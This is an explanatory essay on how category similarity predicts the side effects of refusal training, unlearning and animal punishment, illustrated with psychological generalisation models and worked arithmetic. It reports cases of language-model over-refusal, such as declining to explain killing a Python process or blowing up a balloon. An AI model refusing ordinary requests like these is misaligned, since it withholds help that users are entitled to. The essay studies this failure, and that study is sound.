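# How similarity between categories predicts the side effects of forbidding a behaviour

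## What a trained prohibition is and how its side effects are measured

"How can I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question about how to stop a running program written in Python. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed a language model a few sample refusals of harmful requests, then asked it this question. The model apologised and replied, "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with." Another model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained on such refusals, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and recommended caution when handling balloons.

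The balloon refusal is a side effect of a prohibition, which is training that makes a learner withhold a response to a chosen class of cases. The Python refusal is the same error, but it came from sample text in the prompt, without any training. The chosen class is called the target, which in the balloon case is requests for help with violence and other harm. Collateral damage is wanted behaviour or knowledge outside the target that the learner loses because of the prohibition. The obvious guess is that this damage will fall on whatever most resembles the target. Psychologists were studying the same guess in animals and people, under the name of generalisation, long before language models existed.

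### Refusal training, punishment and unlearning

A language model learns to refuse from examples, as it learns the rest of its conversational behaviour. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical training set of 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers and 1,000 harmful requests, each answered with a safe refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the written answer to each request more probable. The procedure includes no rule for where the harmful class ends, so the model has to infer the boundary from the examples.

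A misplaced boundary results in over-refusal, which is a language model's refusal of a harmless request, whatever the request sounds like. Researchers often define the term more narrowly. Lu and colleagues apply it to benign prompts that share surface features with harmful ones, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) restricts it to a query that "sounds harmful but is actually benign". These narrower definitions suit a designer of test questions, but they would prevent a test of similarity from finding over-refusal among requests that don't sound harmful.

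Refusals also come in degrees. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts, distinguishes full refusal from partial refusal, in which a model mixes declining with answering. Any count of over-refusals therefore depends on a scoring rule. Kim and Kim counted a response to a harmless request as a refusal if it contained an apology or an ethical warning, even if the answer followed. For harmful requests, they counted any attempt to help as compliance.

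Punishment is the animal counterpart of a trained prohibition. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* treats it as an aversive event that depends on the animal's response. In a common experiment, an animal presses a lever for food, and then some presses start to bring a foot shock as well. The animal still gets the food, which distinguishes punishment from extinction, where the experimenter stops the reward, as *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* explains. The target may be pressing one lever, or pressing a lever when a particular light is on. Collateral damage is a drop in pressing on another lever or under another light.

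Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearning from refusal training because refusal training leaves the underlying capability in place, whereas unlearning aims to remove it. Unlearning uses a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which holds the material to keep. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes the correct continuation less probable. Many methods add ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the rest of what the model learned.

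Some spread beyond the training examples is intended. *LACUNA* (2026) lists among the criteria for unlearning that the effect should reach paraphrases of the forgotten material that never occurred in training. The designer wants the effect to cover the whole target and nothing else, but the target's boundary is hard to define. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that one can list the facts to forget but not the facts to keep, because those are all the others. A retain set is therefore a sample of the facts to keep or a substitute for them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) assembles one from texts close in subject to the forget set and from general text such as Wikipedia articles.

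The three procedures differ in what remains afterwards. An animal that has stopped pressing can still press, and a model that refuses may still have the answer, but fully successful unlearning removes the answer from the model. Evidence about one procedure applies to another only to the extent that the spread of the effect depends on something they share. The main candidate is similarity between cases.

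### Similarity as the learner represents it

To say that a balloon question resembles a bomb question, one needs a measure. A neural network turns every input into a list of numbers at each of its layers, and the list at a given layer is the network's representation of that input. The usual way to compare two representations is cosine similarity. Treat each list as an arrow from a common origin and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. In practice this means multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both arrows:

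cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles (unrelated directions) and −1 for opposite arrows.

Suppose each representation has only two entries, with these invented values: (3, 4) for a request for help with a murder, (4, 3) for the Python question, and (4, −3) for a question about how hurricanes form. Each arrow has length 5. The cosine between the murder request and the Python question is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Between the murder request and the hurricane question, it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling every entry makes an arrow longer but doesn't change its direction, so the first cosine would still be 0.96 if the Python question's representation were (8, 6). Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

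A target, however, is a class of cases, each with its own vector. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, average the representations of the forget set and compute the cosine similarity between each retained example and that average. This suits a forget set whose members are much alike. For a mixed set, they suggest comparing retained examples with individual members or clusters instead. The choice between these methods resembles the division in psychology between prototype and exemplar models of categories.

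The choice of network that supplies the representations also matters. Dolgova and Stich use representations from the network that undergoes the unlearning. Rinberg and colleagues measure distances between Wikipedia articles with a separate network, built to turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. A separate network provides the same measure for every learner, but it may arrange topics differently from the learner under study, and the neighbours it finds can be odd. The seven articles closest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, include those on an album of the same name and the blood orange. Lu and colleagues prefer kernel similarity, which instead measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

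### The similarity hypothesis and four rivals

Rinberg and colleagues supply a convenient notation. Let U(θ, c) be the score of model θ on questions about a concept c, and let θ′ be the same model after the prohibition. The loss on c is

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

A damage curve plots this loss, averaged over all concepts at distance x from the target, against x. According to the similarity hypothesis, the curve falls as distance grows and can be forecast before training from measured distances.

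The second claim carries more risk. Any two requests are alike in some respect, so after the fact almost any pattern of loss can pass for an effect of similarity. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, turn the claim into a proper test. They ask a statistical model to predict the damage from features available before unlearning begins, and to do so for subject areas absent from its own training data. The quantity to predict is a ratio built from perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

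ρ = log(perplexity after / before, on the test texts) / log(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

If perplexity rises eightfold on the forget set and twofold on some neighbouring texts, ρ is log 2 / log 8, or one third. A ρ of 0 means that perplexity on the neighbouring texts did not change, 1 means that it rose by the same factor as on the forget set, and anything above 1 means that it rose by a larger factor. The similarity hypothesis fails if damage stays the same or increases with distance from the target, or if forecasts for new targets are no more accurate than a guess that ignores similarity.

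The simplest alternative prediction is that training impairs the learner equally across all questions, so performance on the hurricane question would fall as much as on the balloon question. An animal that has come to fear the whole experimental chamber would show the same flat curve.

Damage might instead follow shared words. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models often refuse because of a single word such as "killing", whatever the rest of the sentence means. Testing this requires questions that are similar in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse. Peleg and colleagues built a set of them around the Challenger disaster, the loss of an American space shuttle in 1986. Suppose a model has to forget how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A question about the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the Pacific seabed, shares little more than the name. A question about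 how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres shares the sentence form. A question about the later loss of the shuttle Columbia is close in meaning but uses a different name. If damage follows shared words, the model should get worse at answering the Challenger Deep question but not the Columbia one, and the reverse if it follows meaning.

A network's representations may place sentences with the same words close together, in which case the word rule and the similarity hypothesis predict the same losses. Separating the two requires comparing cases whose representations are equally far from the target's and testing whether word overlap still predicts which of them show losses.

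Side effects could also peak at intermediate similarity. This idea comes from work on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a later one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) finds the worst forgetting when the two tasks are moderately similar, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites that as a leading result. The intuition is that training on a very different task can leave the old features unchanged, provided the network represents it as different, and a nearly identical task requires little change, while a task in between changes features that the old one still needs. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites an analysis of linear regression in which forgetting is worst when the angle between tasks is 45 degrees, a cosine of about 0.71,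 but in a setting of its own, the most dissimilar tasks fare worst.

It is doubtful that the hump carries over to prohibitions. When two tasks are similar, the older one is protected because both usually require similar outputs. But a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one needs an answer rather than a refusal, so the similarity doesn't protect it in this way.

The remaining explanation is that the learner infers a rule or a character, and distance has no direct role. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives might end up following the rule "refuse anything about chemistry". Damage would then stop at the edge of chemistry, even for questions very similar to those inside it. Or training might make the model behave like an anxious official who declines anything that could lead to a complaint. It would then refuse questions about tax and medicine doses, which are far from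 explosives, but might still answer a chemistry question that no official would worry about. Evidence for this explanation would be pairs of cases at equal distance from the target that have very unequal losses, with a difference between them that one can state in words.

### Baselines and averages

The size of the damage a prohibition does depends on the baseline used for comparison. The easiest baseline is the learner before the prohibition. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* illustrates this with animals that can press two levers for food. The experimenters first check that the animals have no preference, then punish presses on one lever and measure punishment learning by the difference in pressing between the two.

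A drop in lever pressing can still come from general fear. The mice in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* earned food on one lever, where every eighth press also brought a shock. The experimenters recorded when the shocks occurred, then repeated that timing while the same mouse had access to a second lever, regardless of what it did. General fear of shock should reduce pressing on both levers equally, so only the extra reduction on the first lever counts as punishment of the response.

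In unlearning, the original model is an imperfect baseline, because even a clean removal would remove some related knowledge. A model that had never read about anthrax might know a little less about vaccines. A stricter test compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the target. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, calls this comparison the "gold standard". Dolgova and Stich accordingly count a loss as collateral only if retraining would have avoided it. Suppose accuracy on influenza questions is 80% in the original model, 70% after unlearning and 74% in the retrained model. The damage is 10 points relative to the original model but 4 relative to the retrained one.

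Few groups can afford to retrain a large language model just for comparison, and those who compare against the original model instead will tend to overstate the damage close to the target. Choosing test questions carefully removes part of this error. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) count a failure as unintended only if the question is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

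Outsiders who test a released chatbot often have no earlier version to compare it with, so they assume a baseline of zero refusals and measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. This rate can't be used to tell how many of the refusals the safety training caused. It also means little on its own, because a model that answers every request, even harmful ones, gets a perfect score. Measuring only safety isn't enough either, since a model that refuses everything is safe but, as *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) observes, useless. Röttger and colleagues therefore paired their harmless prompts with similar harmful ones, such as "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

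Even with a sound baseline, an average score can hide the losses that the similarity hypothesis concerns. If 20 of a test's 1,000 questions are close to the target and the model starts getting all 20 wrong, its score falls by two percentage points, which looks like a slight general decline. Rinberg and colleagues note that the retain set usually comes from a generic test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, so cases between the target and general knowledge go unmeasured. Their benchmark sorts 352,961 questions into 999 steps of distance from topics related to biological weapons. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method for image classifiers, adding a separate test set of the retained examples with the highest cosine similarity to the forget set.

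Ko and colleagues search for losses instead. They train a second language model to write questions that expose gaps in the unlearned model, including on subjects unrelated to the target, and reward it when the unlearned model answers badly. This can reveal losses that no standard test would have found, but because the search selects for failures, it doesn't measure how common they are. Estimating that requires a fair sample of cases at every distance from the target.

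## What prototype and exemplar models predict

Psychologists use a curve called a generalisation gradient to show how a trained response changes as test cases become less similar to the trained case. Formal models of the gradient turn the similarity hypothesis into numerical predictions that often differ on which harmless cases a prohibition will affect most.

### Shepard's law of generalisation

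In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a single curve for generalisation in all species and with all kinds of stimuli. Once a learner has found that one case has an important consequence, the probability that it will treat another case the same way falls exponentially with the distance d between the two:

g(d) = exp(−c·d)

The expression exp(−c·d) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −c·d. The constant c, called the sensitivity, sets how steeply the curve falls. With c = 1, generalisation is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

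The distance is psychological rather than physical. Shepard obtained it by multidimensional scaling, which takes similarity ratings, or records of which items people confuse, and arranges the items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) lists the materials for which he found the predicted curve, including geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours (in both people and pigeons).

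Shepard also gave an argument for why the curve should take this form. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, start with an animal that finds that an unfamiliar plant is poisonous. The animal can conclude that other plants of the same kind are poisonous too, but it doesn't know how far the kind extends. The kind occupies some region of the map, and the animal knows only that the region includes this plant.

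Suppose the map is a line and the region is an interval of length s. If the interval covers the trained case, the chance that it also covers a case at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero when d is greater than s. If lengths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the average chance is 71% at a distance of 1, 29% at 3 and 13% at 5. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the chance reaches zero at smaller distances for shorter intervals. Other reasonable assumptions about length give much the same shape.

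One assumption gives the exponential exactly. A learner that knows only the average length, 1/λ, and wants to assume as little else as possible should use the distribution p(s) = λ exp(−λs). An interval of length s can cover the trained case from a range of positions of size s, and can cover both cases from a range of size s − d. The chance of covering both, given that it covers the trained case, is therefore

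g(d) = ∫ (s − d) p(s) ds / ∫ s p(s) ds = exp(−λd)

where the upper integral runs from d to infinity and the lower one from 0. On this argument, some over-refusal is what one should expect from a sensible learner. A few refused requests establish that a forbidden region exists but leave its edge uncertain, so the learner extends the refusal to neighbours in proportion to the chance that they fall inside.

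The learner doesn't have to reason this way explicitly. Shepard and Kannappan built a small network with a row of 20 input units and further layers of units that respond to wider and wider stretches of the row. A simple learning rule, applied to one input, produced the exponential gradient without calculating any probabilities.

The law has a known exception for cases that are hard to tell apart, which Nosofsky (1988) attributes to noise in perception. If the same case registers at a slightly different point each time, two similar cases will often be mistaken for each other, and the noise hides the sharp peak of the exponential. The gradient then looks like a Gaussian (a bell curve), which is nearly flat close to the trained case. One of the best-known predictions about contrast examples depends on which of these two shapes the gradient has.

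### Averages and stored cases

Shepard's law deals with a single trained case, but a prohibition covers a class of cases. A prototype model represents that class by its average. The idea draws heavily on experiments in which random dot patterns serve as prototypes and the dots are shifted slightly to make distorted copies. The abstract of Posner and Keele's 1968 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, starts from the finding that people can learn to classify the copies without having seen the prototype. Rosch and Mervis (1975) applied a similar idea to natural categories, which they described as built around their clearest cases. If m is the average of the forbidden cases, a simple prototype model gives a new case x a similarity of exp(−c·d(x, m)).

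An exemplar model keeps every case and adds up the similarities. According to *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Medin and Schaffer proposed the basic model in 1978 and Nosofsky extended it to continuous dimensions. Applied to refusal, it becomes

P(refuse x) = F(x) / (F(x) + G(x))

where F(x) is the sum of exp(−c·d(x, i)) over all stored forbidden cases i, and G(x) is the same sum over the permitted ones.

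The two models can disagree about which harmless case is more similar to the forbidden ones. In an invented example with c = 1, four forbidden cases lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 7, and two harmless test cases lie at 4 and 8. For the case at 4, the exemplar model gives exp(−4) + exp(−3) + exp(−2) + exp(−3) = 0.253. For the case at 8, it gives 0.372, nearly all of it from the forbidden case at 7. The prototype model uses the average of the forbidden cases, 2.5, which gives a similarity of 0.223 at 4 and only 0.004 at 8.

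We can turn these numbers into refusal rates by assuming that the permitted examples are varied enough to contribute the same amount everywhere, and setting G to 0.25. The exemplar model then predicts a refusal rate of 0.253/0.503, or 50%, at 4 and 60% at 8. The prototype model predicts 47% at 4 and 2% at 8.

Refusals of the case at 4 can't distinguish the models, because a difference of three percentage points would be too small to detect above the noise. Harmless cases that lie near an unusual member of the forbidden class but far from the class average are more useful. Suppose the class consists mostly of requests about weapons, plus one about picking a lock. A locksmith's question is close to the lock-picking request and far from the average, so only the exemplar model predicts many refusals.

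One could also train the learner again without the case at 7. The prototype then moves from 2.5 to 1.

| Refusal forecast | Exemplar, all four cases | Exemplar, without 7 | Prototype, all four cases | Prototype, without 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless case at 4 | 50% | 45% | 47% | 17% |
| Harmless case at 8 | 60% | 1% | 2% | under 1% |

The exemplar model predicts that removing one odd example will reduce refusals of the case next to it and have little effect elsewhere. The prototype model predicts the largest reduction for the case at 4, because the average of the examples moves from 1.5 to 3 units away from it. Comparing refusals before and after the removal is a stronger test than a single set of refusal rates, because a general tendency to refuse can't produce either pattern.

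The two models are harder to tell apart when the number of prototypes and the sensitivity can vary. A prototype model with separate averages for the cluster at 0, 1 and 2 and for the case at 7 would also predict side effects at 8. Dolgova and Stich's suggestion of comparing retained examples with clusters of the forget set is a similar compromise between the two models. An exemplar model with low sensitivity behaves like a prototype model. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the summed similarity is 2.97 at 4 and 2.40 at 8, so the order reverses and the case nearer the average has the higher value.

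For the same reason, good performance on an unseen prototype is weak evidence that the learner has stored an average. Suppose four exemplars lie at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the centre. With c = 0.5, the summed similarity is 2.43 at the empty centre and 2.35 at each corner, because the centre is fairly close to all four exemplars. With c = 1, it is higher at the corners, at 1.62 compared with 1.47 at the centre. Nosofsky and Johansen use this similarity to many exemplars at once to explain why a prototype often has an advantage in tests, even in a model that stores only individual cases.

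Researchers still disagree about prototype and exemplar models. Homa and colleagues ran an experiment in which people never saw the same dot pattern twice during training. They regarded the results as a severe challenge to exemplar models, since a learner has little opportunity to memorise a pattern that appears once. In *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, Hu and Nosofsky (2022) start from this experiment and defend an exemplar account of the same kind of task.

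### Attention weights

Requests differ in more than one respect, so the distance between them depends on how much each difference counts. Nosofsky's model gives every dimension an attention weight. With two dimensions and weights that add up to 1, a common version of the distance is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂|

The larger a dimension's weight, the more differences along it reduce similarity. Suppose the dimensions are violent wording and intended harm. "Kill a person" and "kill a Python process" match on wording and differ by one unit on harm. With c = 4 and equal weights, their similarity is exp(−2), or 0.14. It falls to 0.03 if harm has 90% of the weight and rises to 0.67 if harm has 10%.

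The training set helps determine how much weight each feature gets. If all the harmful examples contain violent words and none of the harmless ones do, wording separates the classes as well as harm does, so the examples provide no basis for giving harm more weight. Adding a few harmless examples with violent wording makes harm the better predictor.

This suggests that contrast examples can work in two ways. With fixed weights, a permitted example mainly helps nearby cases. Adding one at position 8 on the earlier line cuts the exemplar model's forecast there from 60% to 23%, but the forecast at 4 only falls from 50% to 49%. If the example also changes the weights, it can help distant cases, because every harmless request with violent wording moves away from the target. An experimenter could distinguish the two by adding contrast examples about killing computer processes and then testing harmless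 questions about killing time or killing weeds.

### Spence's theory of peak shift

Contrast examples can also shift where refusal is strongest. In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed that an animal trained to respond to one stimulus and not to another acquires two overlapping gradients, a tendency to respond centred on the rewarded stimulus and a tendency to hold back centred on the unrewarded one. The animal's behaviour depends on the difference between them.

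In a trained prohibition, refusal takes the place of the rewarded response. Put the target at 0 and a permitted contrast example at 1, use Gaussian gradients, and let permission have half the strength of refusal:

net refusal(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

At the target this is 1 − 0.303 = 0.697. To find the maximum, set the slope to zero, which gives

x exp(−x²/2) = ½ (x − 1) exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

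The solution is approximately x = −0.29, where net refusal peaks at 0.741. The learner therefore refuses most strongly in a case it never trained on, which lies on the side of the target away from the contrast example. This effect is called peak shift. It occurs because a small step to the left of the target reduces refusal only slightly, since the bell curve is almost flat near its top, but reduces permission more, since permission is already on the steep part of its curve.

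Peak shift depends on the rounded top of the Gaussian gradient. With the exponential gradients of Shepard's law, refusal and permission both fall by the same proportion with each step to the left of the target, so the difference between them also falls and the peak stays at 0. If Nosofsky is right about when gradients become Gaussian, Spence's calculation predicts peak shift for cases that the learner can barely tell apart, but not for cases that it can easily tell apart.

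Peak shift is a relative effect. Subtracting permission never raises refusal above its earlier level, and at −0.29 refusal falls from 0.958 to 0.741. However, refusal falls unevenly across cases. Harmless cases at −1 and +1 are equally far from the target, and refusal starts at 0.607 for both. After training with a contrast example at +1, net refusal falls to 0.107 at +1 but only to 0.539 at −1.

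If the harmless contrast examples all differ from the forbidden requests in the same direction, most of the over-refusal in the other direction should therefore remain. If a developer wants a model to refuse requests for help with poisoning, for example, the contrast examples might all be simpler than those requests, such as questions about which cleaning products to keep apart. Over-refusal should then fall on everyday questions but persist on a toxicologist's technical ones. A benchmark made up of everyday questions would show the improvement but miss the over-refusal that remains.

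Contrast examples on both sides fix the asymmetry. Subtracting a second permission gradient of the same strength at −1 brings the peak back to 0 and lowers net refusal to 0.039 at both harmless cases. It also reduces refusal of the target from 0.697 to 0.393. In this model, contrast examples very close to the target weaken the prohibition unless the learner also gets better at telling them apart from the target.

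Livesey and McLaren (2009) judge that Spence's theory fits animal behaviour reasonably well. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *The shape of some wavelength generalization gradients*, a 1961 paper by Blough, the theory predicts peak shift in pigeons but not the effects of extinction and motivation.

Livesey and McLaren point out, however, that most experiments in which people categorise stimuli along a simple dimension produce a curve that keeps rising beyond the trained case and has no peak. An exemplar model can reproduce this. With one forbidden case at 0, one permitted case at 1 and Gaussian similarity, the ratio F/(F + G) is 62% at the target, 82% at −1 and 97% at −3, because similarity to the permitted case (G) falls proportionally faster than similarity to the forbidden one (F). Adding the constant 0.25 to G restores a peak near −0.8. The curve's shape beyond the forbidden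 case therefore depends on how the learner treats cases unlike any it has seen, which the forbidden and permitted examples don't determine.

A person who has worked out a rule such as "the greener it is, the more likely" would also produce a steadily rising curve. If some people follow that rule and others respond by similarity to the trained colour, averaging their rising curves and symmetrical humps could give a hump that leans to one side, which looks like peak shift even though no individual shows it. *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2019) reports two experiments that tested this explanation. An average over several language models, or over several training runs of one model, could mislead in the same way.

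### The number and spread of examples

In the exemplar model, collecting more examples of forbidden requests makes a prohibition less precise if nothing else changes. Doubling every forbidden case in the earlier example doubles the summed similarities, and with G still at 0.25, the forecast refusal rises from 50% to 67% at 4 and from 60% to 75% at 8. Doubling the permitted examples as well would cancel the effect.

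A Bayesian extension of Shepard's argument makes the opposite prediction. It adds the assumption that the examples were drawn at random from the forbidden region. If that region is an interval of length h, the probability of drawing any particular point is proportional to 1/h, and for n points it is proportional to 1/hⁿ. The examples therefore favour the shortest interval that contains them all. This preference for smaller hypotheses is called the size principle.

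Suppose the examples span a range r, and compare an interval of exactly that length with one that is longer by e. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the odds on the longer one are

1 / (1 + e/r)ⁿ

When the examples span r = 10 and the extension is e = 10, the odds are 1 to 4 with two examples and 1 to 1,024 with ten. If the ten examples span 40 instead, the odds for the same extension are about 1 to 9. So the principle predicts that refusal will spread less when there are more examples within a given range, and more when the same number covers a wider range.

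A prototype model with a fixed c predicts that the number and spread of the examples have no effect if their average stays the same. Examples at 0, 1, 2 and 7 would have the same effect as four copies of an example at 2.5. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the models by changing the number of examples while holding their range constant, and then changing the range while holding the number constant.

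The weak point of the size principle is its assumption that examples are drawn at random. People who assemble refusal data often look for requests that are blatant or that got past an earlier version of the model. If the way the examples were chosen didn't depend on the size of the region, their number gives no evidence about its width, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many there are. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, calls the case for treating the principle as a law "far from conclusive". It is also unclear why ordinary training of a network should follow the principle, since each refused example only pushes the model towards refusing.

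Spread also affects the speed of learning. In Shepard and Kannappan's simulations, sharp boundaries soon formed around five rewarded cases out of 20 when the five were neighbours, but learning took longer when they were scattered among unrewarded cases. When a target is scattered among harmless requests, a model should likewise go through a longer period of both complying with target requests and refusing harmless ones.

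In the Bayesian version, the candidate regions can be any sets of cases, so the model doesn't require intervals or even a map. If a region is a whole topic, such as chemistry, generalisation stops at the topic's edge, as it would under a rule. This weakens the opposition between similarity and rules, because the same way of weighing hypotheses produces a smooth gradient when the learner considers only compact regions and steps when it considers named topics.

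### Asymmetric similarity

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, and the same is true of cosine similarity. If damage depended on nothing else, forbidding A would harm B exactly as much as forbidding B harms A. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity doesn't work this way. He treated each object as a set of features and proposed the contrast model:

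S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The model adds the value of f for the features that both have, weighted by θ, and subtracts its values for the features that only a has, weighted by α, and those that only b has, weighted by β. Tversky expected people judging how similar a is to b to focus on a, which makes α larger than β. A less prominent object should then seem more similar to a prominent one than the reverse.

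He found this with several kinds of material. Of 69 participants, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two groups of 77 people then rated 21 pairs of countries, and the average similarity was higher when the more prominent country came second. The effect also appeared in errors, where wording couldn't explain it. People judged whether two letters flashed on a screen were the same. When the fixed standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains F, they wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials, compared with 12.4% when the roles were reversed.

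Applying this to a prohibition requires deciding which request is the object in focus. If the learner compares each new request with the forbidden one, the new request is in focus. Forbidding a prominent topic should then harm its obscure neighbours more than forbidding an obscure topic harms its prominent neighbours.

The Bayesian account also predicts an asymmetry, but the asymmetry can run in the opposite direction. Generalisation from a forbidden case to a new one depends on how many of the candidate sets that contain the forbidden case also contain the new one. In a simple example, each feature is one candidate set, and all sets have equal weight. A rich case and a sparse case share six features, and the rich case has four more of its own while the sparse case has two. Generalisation is then 6/10 from rich to sparse and 6/8 from sparse to rich. The ratio version of Tversky's model gives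 6/8 from rich to sparse and 6/10 from sparse to rich if only the new case's unshared features reduce similarity. Researchers who remove concepts from image models can test which direction holds by removing each of two related concepts in turn.

Unequal damage in such an experiment could come from differences in familiarity rather than from asymmetric similarity. In the exemplar model, a familiar topic has many stored permitted examples nearby, which lower its forecast refusal rate. Suppose the summed similarity to the forbidden cases is 0.3 in both directions. A harmless topic whose summed similarity to permitted examples (G) is 1 then has a forecast refusal rate of 23%, and one with G = 0.25 has a rate of 55%. To attribute the difference to asymmetric similarity, an experimenter would first have to choose two topics that the learner knew equally well.

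Tversky also objected that a map can't represent some patterns of similarity. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. On a map, two places close to a third must be fairly close to each other. A single map will therefore sometimes predict that damage will spread between two cases because both resemble a third, even though they resemble it in unrelated ways.

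### Measuring similarity independently

All these models depend on a measure of similarity, so a forecast is only as good as the method used to obtain that measure. If the evidence that two requests are similar is that the model refuses both, then similarity can't explain the refusals. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out a more basic objection from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He argued that any two things share indefinitely many properties, so calling them similar means nothing until one specifies in what respect, and the explanation then comes from that respect.

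Medin and colleagues accept much of this. They cite a study in which people rated a snake and a raccoon as much less alike when given no context than when thinking about pets. They defend similarity by arguing that such changes are systematic, because comparing two things helps to determine which respects count. This makes similarity useful if one can state the context in advance. It does not justify adjusting attention weights until the model matches the refusals, because an exemplar model with enough dimensions and free weights could match a great many patterns.

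Shepard's law has a similar problem. Psychological distance "can only be inferred by indirect means" (Chater and Vitányi, 2003, *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*), and psychologists dispute whether a suitable internal map exists even for pure tones. The usual tests build the map from the same responses that the law has to explain.

Marjieh and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on natural images, with 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 judgments of generalisation from 2,406 people, who said how likely one animal, fruit or vegetable was to have a made-up enzyme if another had it. They then built a separate map from each set of judgments and fitted curves to that same set. For generalisation, an exponential curve explained 52% of the variation between pairs of animals, 32% for fruits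 and 20% for vegetables. A straight line did almost as well, at 50%, 30% and 18%.

Each map was built from the judgments it was meant to explain, so these figures bear on the shape of the gradient but can't establish that similarity predicts generalisation. A better guide is the correlation between the judgments about enzymes and similarity ratings from other people. It was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables, which means the ratings accounted for 50%, 30% and 13% of the variation. Noise explains part of the remaining variation, as two random halves of the vegetable generalisation data correlated at only 0.19. Still, rated similarity predicts generalisation imperfectly, and how well it does so varies a great deal with the subject matter.

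Neural networks have an advantage here because a researcher can read their representations before the prohibition begins. The researcher still has to make several choices, including the layer, the distance measure, the sensitivity c and the attention weights. A test as strict as the one by Su and colleagues requires fixing all of them before forecasting the damage from new targets.

Training can also change the distances between cases. Shepard and Kannappan let their network adjust its internal connections while it learned ten responses in succession, all with the same boundary between rewarded and unrewarded cases. A new response learned afterwards spread less across that boundary, as if the space there had stretched. The space stretched much more slowly than the network learned the responses, so distances measured before refusal training should predict side effects better when the training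 is short than when it is long.

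## What the mathematics of training predicts

Prototype and exemplar models start from a measure of similarity and assume a curve that relates it to behaviour. For a neural network, one can derive both the measure and the curve from the training procedure. The network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so a training step that changes its reply to one request also changes its replies to others.

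### The effect of one training step

Take a model that multiplies each entry of a request's representation x by a weight and adds up the results to get a refusal score, θ·x. A score of 0 means an even chance of refusal, and higher scores make refusal more likely. To make the model refuse a harmful request u, gradient descent adds a multiple of u's own representation to the weights:

θ_new = θ + η(1 − p)u

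Here p is the current probability of refusing u, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The score of any other request o therefore rises by η(1 − p)(o·u). The invented representations used earlier for the murder request and the Python question have an inner product of 0.96 when scaled to length 1. If p is 0.1 and η is 1, one step on the murder request raises its score by 0.90 and the Python question's by 0.86. The hurricane question's score doesn't change, because its representation is at right angles to the murder request's.

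Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the general version for a network that chooses among many possible outputs. After one step on input x_u with desired output y_u, the log probabilities of the outputs for another input x_o change by

Δ log π(y | x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u) + a remainder of order η²

G is the gap between the model's current prediction for x_u and the desired output. It shrinks as the model learns, so training on a refusal that already has a probability of 99% changes the model little. K measures how much the model's outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights. It is the product of the gradients at both inputs, which list how much each output score would change if each weight changed slightly. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. Raising every score equally doesn't change the probabilities,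 so A subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current prediction.

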